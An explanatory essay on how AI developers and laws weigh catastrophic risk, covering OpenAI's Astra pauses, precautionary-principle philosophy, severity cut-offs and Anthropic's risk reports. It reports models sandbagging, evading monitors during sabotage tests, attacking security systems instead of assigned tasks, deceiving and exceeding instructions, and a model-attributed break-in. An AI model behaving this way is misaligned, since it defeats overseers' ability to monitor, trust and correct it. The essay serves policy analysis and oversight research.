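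OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also extended its monitoring beyond reinforcement learning and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first.

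On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. In the same announcement it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it released the model on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that access began with a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Only a small group of testers initially received the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

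If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, Astra would have gone without the additional protections for another 25 days. Because OpenAI acted early, it had safeguards it considered adequate by the time it applied the designation, so the designation did not trigger the framework's halt in development.

OpenAI also paused training that summer for another reason, the break-in at Hugging Face, which came before the August announcement about Astra. OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models, including Sol and a more capable unreleased one. For a test of hacking ability, it had made these models less likely to refuse cyber requests. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. It held back larger runs for longer and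 restarted a large one on 28 August.

The two episodes are easy to confuse because the two-week pause covered some of Astra's training, and because OpenAI described both on 18 August as reasons for slowing down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that day that the company had determined Astra to be a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote only that the model "may meet" the threshold. The September announcement is clearer and links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. That pause was a response to harm that had already happened, while OpenAI took the precautionary steps on 7 August because of an ability it had not yet confirmed.

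OpenAI did not apply the same caution to every danger it could not rule out. It acknowledged at release that Astra, besides sandbagging undetected, sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it behaved better in other tests. In one set of tests, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task 56% of the time, while Astra never did. These results are evidence about Astra's behaviour, but they don't rule out evasion. OpenAI had a Critical threshold for hacking but none for a model's ability to escape monitoring, so only the doubt about hacking triggered a pause.

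### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model planned for October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay and reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

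Testers had observed the behaviour that worried them, so in this case OpenAI was not acting on an unproven danger. The concern was what the model tended to do, whereas in August it had been what Astra might be able to do. Deception is not one of the three areas in which OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds, so the company made its most drastic release decision of the year outside the system of High and Critical levels. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for making it.

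### When precaution agrees with expected value

Acting before a danger is proven can look like a rejection of expected-value reasoning, but often the two agree. Suppose that safeguards cost *c* and would prevent a loss *L* if the model is dangerous. The developer doesn't know whether it is, and puts the probability at *p*. Without safeguards the expected loss is *pL*, and with them the developer pays *c* for certain. Safeguards are therefore worth their cost if

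*pL* > *c*, that is, if *p* > *c*/*L*.

With a cost of 10 and a possible loss of 1,000, the outcomes are as follows.

| | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | −10 | −10 |
| No safeguards | −1,000 | 0 |

The break-even probability is 10/1,000, or 1%. A developer that thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous faces an expected loss of 50 without safeguards, five times what they cost. It should install them even though the model is probably harmless. It needs only enough evidence to judge whether *p* is above 1%, not a precise estimate.

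A developer can use the same ratio to decide how strong its evidence of safety should be. A company that drops safeguards once it is 95% confident that a model is harmless accepts a 5% chance of danger. If the break-even point is 1%, it should require 99% confidence. Scientists often demand strong evidence before they report an effect. When missing a danger is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should instead demand strong evidence before it reports that there is no danger.

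The formula assumes that safeguards always work. If they prevent only half the expected loss, the break-even probability doubles to 2%. Being able to remove safeguards later lowers the break-even probability. Suppose that further tests will show within a month whether the model is dangerous, that a month of safeguards costs 1, and that thieves would steal a dangerous model's unprotected weights within that month. Spending 1 would then prevent a loss of 1,000 if the model is dangerous, so the break-even probability falls to 0.1%.

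Precautionary and expected-value rules recommend different actions when the danger is very unlikely or the response is very expensive. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss in the table is 1, so safeguards costing 10 are not worth adopting under an expected-value rule. A developer that must act whenever it cannot rule out danger would still have to adopt them, unless it treats a chance that small as ruled out. If the only available response is to withhold the model at a cost of 500, the break-even probability rises to 50%, and being unable to rule out danger is far from enough to justify withholding it on expected value.

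Neither company published figures for *c* and *L*, but the safeguards for Opus 4 seem clearly worth their cost. They were moderately costly, the potential loss included a pandemic, and one virology score was above the level that Anthropic took as a sign of danger. OpenAI's steps in August cost more because they delayed research and a major product, but OpenAI already had strong evidence about what Astra could do, and the delay lasted only weeks.

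### Precaution as a rival principle

Some philosophers defend precaution as an alternative to weighing probabilities. The term "precautionary principle" comes from environmental policy, where it has weak and strong versions. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Someone who reasons by expected value can accept this, since limiting the rule to cost-effective measures leaves room to compare costs and benefits. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, is stronger because it does not mention cost-effectiveness and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

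Under maximin, the best-known formal rule for this kind of caution, a developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcome is −10 with safeguards and −1,000 without them, so the developer would install safeguards. It would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if the worst outcome with safeguards were −999. The economist John Harsanyi mocked this feature in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) with the example of a person following maximin who would have to turn down an excellent job in another city for a miserable one at home, because the flight might crash.

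Maximin can even count against safeguards. If they could fail, the worst outcome with them is the catastrophe plus their cost (−1,010), which is worse than the catastrophe alone (−1,000). A developer that looked only at worst outcomes would therefore not pay for them. Real safeguards always have some chance of failing, and Anthropic expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

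Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), avoids the absurd cases by limiting maximin to situations that meet three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so that purely imaginary disasters don't determine the choice.

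Whether Gardiner's conditions hold depends on which choice the developer is making. They fit fairly well when the choice is between releasing a model with safeguards and releasing it without them. Anthropic was unsure how the results of its trial would translate into real attacks, the threat was realistic, and the money it could save by omitting safeguards was trivial compared with the harm of a pandemic. The condition about gains fails when the choice is between releasing a model and withholding it, at least in the view of developers, who believe their models bring very large benefits. A critic who thinks those benefits are modest or can easily wait could accept Gardiner's argument and conclude that the developer should withhold the model.

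Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions have risks of their own. A strong precautionary principle that forbids any action with a possible catastrophic result also forbids many of the measures meant to prevent catastrophe, and so gives no guidance. People think it gives guidance, he argues, because they notice some risks and overlook others. The extra checks on Astra are a good example of a precaution with its own risks. OpenAI warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If the checks delay defenders in finding flaws that attackers go on to exploit, they contribute to the kind of harm they were supposed to prevent.

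Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a usable version of the principle must specify how much evidence of how serious a harm justifies a precaution. The precaution must pass the same test, so the principle permits it without contradiction if it does not create a comparably serious and plausible danger. This reply works well for Anthropic's classifiers, since blocking a few legitimate biology questions is not a catastrophe. It is weaker for cybersecurity, where the same ability serves attackers and defenders. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, if people also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

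Martin Peterson makes a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He takes the principle to mean that if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, people should prefer the option that makes catastrophe less likely. He then proves that it conflicts with three other requirements of rational choice:

- A person can rank all the options consistently.
- An option that turns out at least as well as another in every circumstance does not rank below it.
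- Some change in the likelihood of catastrophe can exactly balance a change in the ordinary, non-catastrophic outcomes.

The conflict centres on the last requirement. Suppose that two releases have the same tiny chance of catastrophe, but one would also help to cure a disease. Some slight increase in the more useful release's catastrophe risk should make the two equally good. But the precautionary principle requires strictly preferring the less risky release whenever the risks differ at all, so the two can never be equally good.

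In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem rejects several of Peterson's premises. He argues that catastrophes and ordinary benefits may have no common measure, in which case an exact balance between them is not guaranteed. He also argues that Peterson's formulation does not adequately state the principle. Peterson defended his conclusion in a reply. H. Orri Stefánsson later proved related results in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), which show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods.

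Someone who refuses all such trade-offs can therefore hold the strict principle consistently, but a company that releases powerful models cannot, because each release accepts some additional risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. Peterson's argument still lets such a company apply precaution to its beliefs. In *Should the Precautionary Principle Guide Our Actions or Our Beliefs?* (2007), he rejects the principle as a rule for choosing actions but defends it as a guide to belief. On this view, it can be reasonable to treat a danger as real on incomplete evidence when wrongly dismissing it would be much worse than wrongly assuming it.

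### Which version the companies followed

Anthropic's 2025 rule was close to the version that Peterson defends. When the evidence about a model was unclear, the rule required staff to assume that the model might have crossed the threshold, and the usual requirements for a model above the threshold then applied. OpenAI reasoned the same way on 7 August but applied the consequences only in part, because Astra work that met the new security requirements could continue.

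Neither company followed maximin. Each released its model with safeguards it knew to be imperfect, and a catastrophe remained possible. If withholding the model counts as safe, a developer that looked only at worst outcomes would have withheld it. The companies also did not follow the strict principle that Peterson attacks, because each could have made a catastrophe caused by its own model less likely by withholding it.

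Their conduct fits the weaker, Rio version, in which uncertainty is no excuse for omitting affordable protection. An expected-value reasoner with plausible estimates would probably have installed the same safeguards. But Anthropic's written rule required them regardless of their cost or the likelihood of the danger, so it would also have applied to a model for which they were not worth the cost. Anthropic could accept this in 2025 because ASL-3 was affordable. If the rule had required withholding the model for a year, the company would have faced a much harder choice between following the rule and acting on its estimate of the benefits.

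## Severity cut-offs and numerical risk limits

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a risk can count as catastrophic if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It is easy to mistake those figures for the amount of harm that the state will tolerate, but they only help to determine which risks a developer must cover in its safety framework. A policy can use a number of deaths, *S*, in three ways:

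- A severity cut-off brings harms of size *S* or more within the policy. Other rules then determine whether the developer may take the risk.
- An absolute cap forbids any chance of a harm that large: P(harm ≥ *S*) = 0.
- A risk threshold allows some chance of it, up to a limit: P(harm ≥ *S*) ≤ *L*, over a stated period such as a year.

No developer of powerful models could show that its probability of causing a catastrophe is zero, as an absolute cap would require, because every release carries some chance of contributing to one. The nearest workable equivalent is a "red line", which *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* defines as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines, one of which rules out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without people's explicit permission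 and assistance. A developer can test for that ability, at least roughly.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

SB 53 attaches several conditions to its figures, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must materially contribute to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A $5 billion cyberattack in which criminals closely directed the model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no numerical probability for a material risk.

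An earlier draft of California's law had a cut-off of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also lowered its figure. The original RAISE Act covered harm to 100 or more people, and the amended law covers harm to more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law but adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. This exclusion is important because share values can fall by far more than $1 billion in a day. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

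New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including violations of the developer's own framework. Neither state sets a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, but both require developers to comply with the thresholds they choose.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses figures close to California's but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a much higher cut-off. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes another figure, from xAI. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe. Its current policy defines the term without a number, but Anthropic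 must still use California's definition to comply with the state's law.

| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion, excluding falls in share value |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
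| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's current policy | No figure | No figure |

OpenAI's two severity cut-offs differ by a factor of at least 20 for deaths and 100 for money, yet its capability thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks are almost the same in both documents. In both, for example, a model crosses a threshold when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If OpenAI had based its capability thresholds on the size of the harm, such a large change should have moved them, so the severity cut-off seems to have had little influence on where OpenAI set them.

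### Harm below the cut-off

An expected-value rule includes harm of every size, whereas a severity cut-off excludes any harm below it. Suppose a model contributes to ten separate incidents a year that each kill 40 people, and has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 5,000. The smaller incidents cause 400 deaths a year, and the attack adds 50 expected deaths. A policy with a cut-off of 50 deaths per incident covers only the attack.

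SB 53 also requires that the harm come from a single incident. If fraudsters used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the total would be $2 billion, but SB 53 would not cover it unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. By contrast, an earlier version of Meta's framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, included widespread economic damage from fraud and scams in its list of catastrophic outcomes.

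How much expected harm a severity cut-off leaves out depends on how common very large disasters are compared with small ones. Suppose the number of incidents that kill at least *N* people is proportional to 1/*N*^α, where α is greater than 1 and the smallest incidents kill one person. Incidents that kill at least *S* people then account for a fraction *S*^(1−α) of all expected deaths.

| α | Share from incidents with at least 50 deaths | Share from incidents with at least 1,000 deaths |
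|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 68% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 21% | 6% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.1% |

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), found a pattern of this kind in terrorist attacks, with α at about 1.4. Nobody knows the figure for AI. People who fear human extinction expect the largest disasters to cause most of the harm. If they are right, a cut-off leaves out little of that harm, but if most of it comes from frequent smaller incidents, a framework with a cut-off covers only a small part.

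A severity cut-off makes practical sense because courts, police and product regulators already deal with smaller harms and can learn from one accident before the next. But a developer that counts all of a model's benefits and only the harms above the cut-off has not calculated the expected value of releasing it.

A severity cut-off also puts an attack that kills 60 people in the same class as one that kills billions. If a developer applied a single probability limit to the whole class, it would accept the same chance of either.

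### What the EU Code requires

California law defines how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires developers of advanced models to define an acceptable level, without giving a figure. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

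A signatory must describe and justify its "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which it considers a risk acceptable. These criteria include a series of risk tiers and outline the safeguards each tier requires. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

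Before putting a model on the market, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the developer must use the assessment's result to decide whether to proceed.

The Code's tiers take the form of a threshold rule. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must be measurable, based on capabilities and set in advance, so a developer cannot relax its standard just before a release. But each developer chooses its own standard, so two companies could comply with the Code while accepting very different levels of risk. Developers must justify their criteria, but this limits their discretion only if regulators are willing to reject weak justifications.

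OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers "the scale and probability of harm" when it reviews residual risk. It also adds safety margins and records the conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. But the framework doesn't include the estimates or a maximum probability that outsiders could compare them with.

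### How companies score on risk tolerance

OpenAI is not unusual in this. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others reviewed the results. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

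Some of the criteria concerned risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept. Meta scored highest on these, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI earned slight credit for putting numbers on severe harm, but it did not say what probability of that harm it would accept. Hardly any company scored above zero for explaining how it chose its tolerance or for seeking outside guidance on it.

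The percentages should be read with some caution. SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier proposal by some of its own staff, and it had helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies it scored. The study scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. It measured whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company with a risk limit far too high to be useful could outscore one with no limit. The finding that no company paired a severity with a maximum probability is more reliable, because it does not depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria.

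### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide how much risk is too much and then derive their capability thresholds from that limit. A company would model how particular capabilities could lead to harm and set each capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

Suppose again that people make *n* serious attempts at a catastrophic attack each year, and that a model raises the chance of success from *q*₀ to *q*₁. The added risk stays within a limit of *L* expected catastrophes a year if

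*q*₁ − *q*₀ ≤ *L*/*n*.

With a limit of 0.001, the model may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most 0.05 percentage points if there are two attempts a year, or 10 percentage points if there is one attempt a century. The company can also use the limit to work out how effective its safeguards must be. The model in the earlier example added 0.08 expected catastrophes a year when there were two attempts a year, so its safeguards would have to remove 98.75% of the added risk to meet the limit. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk includes no such figure.

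Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help companies divide their safety budgets sensibly. A company that sets its thresholds for hacking and biology separately may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. They concede that risk estimates could solve this problem without any limit. The advantage of a limit is that a company that has committed to it in advance cannot look at an inconvenient estimate and decide that the risk is acceptable after all, though it can still adjust the estimate.

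One objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its developers cannot foresee or answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already faces this problem when it decides who is liable for an injury, and that a regulator could limit the threshold to direct effects. Harm from a terrorist's use of a model would count, but harm to workers the model displaces would not. This reply works for a risk threshold, which is meant to prevent particular disasters, but it would be less convincing in a full comparison of benefits and harms, where leaving out indirect effects could change the result.

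Another objection is that setting any limit requires judgments about the value of a life or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a strong argument for stating the judgments openly, but it doesn't help companies choose the number.

Other industries do not supply an obvious number either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. The number also depends on how many hazards it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards from a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI companies that judge each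 risk separately have no equivalent limit on the combined risk.

A limit can also become stricter as the harm grows. If the benefit is fixed, an expected-value rule requires the probability to be ten times lower when the harm is ten times greater. Some regulators go further. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the probability limit is a hundred times lower for ten times as many deaths.

### Estimates of AI risk

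A risk threshold is only useful if someone can estimate the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimating the risk of rare or new catastrophes may produce "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear cut-off.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% with safeguards on both models and DNA synthesis. The rise of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. These estimates link AI ability to risk, as Koessler and colleagues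 ask, but they rest on opinion because there are no data from such an epidemic.

Estimates of extinction risk differ more. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports the results of a tournament held in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

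The eightfold disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters affects a decision only when the risk limit lies between their estimates. If society set the limit at 1%, the experts would find a breach and the superforecasters would not. Both groups would conclude that AI exceeds a limit of one in a million by a factor of thousands. A harder problem for a company is that these forecasts cover AI as a whole, and there is no agreed way to assign a share of the risk to one model.

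Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If a risk estimate could be ten times too low and the limit is 0.01%, the developer would release a model only if the estimate were below 0.001%. The margin gives some protection against honest mistakes, but it also delays some models that are safe enough.

To make deliberate underestimates harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, so that no one person controls the final figure. However, the company must multiply these estimates, which compounds errors in the same direction. If the estimates for all five stages are half what they should be, the result is 1/32 of the correct figure.

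Some people think AI is too new for numerical limits. At a workshop during the 2025 AI Action Summit, some participants pointed to the lack of data on past incidents and the difficulty of assessing a technology with so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it, according to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*.

### What the experts would accept

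A survey on thresholds by researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that experts want risk limits but do not trust risk estimates enough to follow them automatically. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
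| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| The lack of reliable estimates makes thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Companies should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should settle the decision | 0.00 |

The average of zero on the survey's last statement is close to Koessler and colleagues' position that a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it. The two studies are not fully independent, since Jonas Schuett worked on both. The survey also included no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they are.

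Respondents from private companies were neutral on average (−0.08) on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Across the survey, respondents disagreed most strongly with the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). Companies still choose their own thresholds under the laws of California and New York and the EU Code.

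## Where benefits and competitors enter the decision

A developer that sets its own limits can also choose what to weigh against the risk. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each allow themselves to consider a model's benefits, the conduct of rival companies, or both, and Anthropic has gone furthest in doing so.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, aims to ensure that the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". This is close to an expected-value rule that counts everyone's benefits and costs, not just the company's. The policy still contains capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer determines what Anthropic must do.

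### Company plans and industry recommendations

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its safeguards as steps it would take regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy, released that month, lists for each capability threshold what Anthropic plans to do by itself and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

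| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can stand in for the rare specialists needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | The same argument for well-funded attackers |
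| A misaligned model in a sensitive position could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and test models' alignment | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

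In the first row, the two columns list nearly the same requirements, and Anthropic expects to meet both. The gap is wider for new weapons and automated research, where the industry recommendation would probably require Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic plans to research stronger security but does not promise to reach that level.

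*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private company data, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's July models were over the threshold, though METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

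Under a strict threshold rule, Anthropic would then have had to meet the recommended standard or stop. Under version 3.4, it has to carry out its own plan, including the security projects it had already launched by April.

Anthropic has also moved its threshold for new biological weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and since May it has covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the new wording fits the threat better. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help, yet places them below the new threshold. That position would have been hard to maintain under the old wording.

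### The risk-benefit determination

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff describe each threat, the tests they ran, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. They must also include a risk-benefit determination explaining "whether, and if so why" the benefits justify the identified risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make development and deployment decisions based on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

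This is weaker than the rule "release if *B* − *pC* > 0". The policy does not specify what Anthropic must do if the benefits fail to justify the risks. Anthropic also tends to make the determination after releasing a model, since a report covers models that people are already using. If it releases a much more capable model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but it need not weigh them against the benefits until the next report is due.

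Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must commission an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review at any time, but had not done so for the August 2026 report. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic will in effect be grading its own work. They still consider the reports an improvement, because no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

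### How the August 2026 report weighs benefits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the models in use on 15 July. One of them, which Anthropic calls Model 2, was slightly more capable than Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company intended to keep it in-house. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe as low for misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its previous rating for misalignment was "very low", and it attributed the increase to uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

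The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the document section by section. On misalignment, he explains, Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It divides misalignment into kinds and adds up

*p* × *h* × *u*

for each kind, where *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm which gets past the safeguards. This is expected-value reasoning, at least about harm. But Anthropic mostly fills in the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure what goes into it.

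The report does give numbers for new biological weapons. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses it or lets it escape at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the total for ten such groups.

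The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If such a weapon killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be between 1,000 and 400,000 deaths per decade. Mowshowitz thinks even the high figure is too low, and he distrusts arguments that make a disaster look unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely steps. To use the range in a decision about Claude, Anthropic would also have to estimate how much of the probability its own models add.

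The figures also depend on safeguards working as described. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that, for almost a year, the biological classifiers did not run on traffic from about 50,000 contractors because it was labeled for internal use.

Nothing comparable appears on the benefits side, which in Mowshowitz's account is a list of things that Anthropic does well. It delayed the wide release of a powerful model called Mythos Preview, refused to let customers use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, supported safety laws, studied alignment and published information about risk. Anthropic concludes from this that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test. In a similar section of its first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic argued that it chose especially beneficial uses of AI, made safer practices workable for others and informed the world about the technology.

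These benefits come mostly from having Anthropic among the leading developers rather than from any particular model, and the difference can change the decision. Suppose that Anthropic's existing models and activities have a net value of +100, and that a new model would bring a benefit of 5 and an expected loss of 20. The company as a whole would still have a net value of +85 and pass. An expected-value rule compares the outcomes with and without the new model, and would reject the release because it lowers the net value by 15. The policy calls for an assessment of each model, with similar ones grouped together, so Anthropic could make this comparison under its existing rules.

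Anthropic has published some figures on benefits elsewhere. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits Claude with helping defenders find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. It also reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. These are real benefits, but to weigh the software flaws against an expected number of deaths, someone would first have to estimate how many of the flaws attackers would have exploited, how much damage they would have done, and how many the defenders would have found with a different model. Anthropic's accounting is also uneven, because it includes cyber defence among the benefits while cyberattacks are not one of the three catastrophic risks in the August report.

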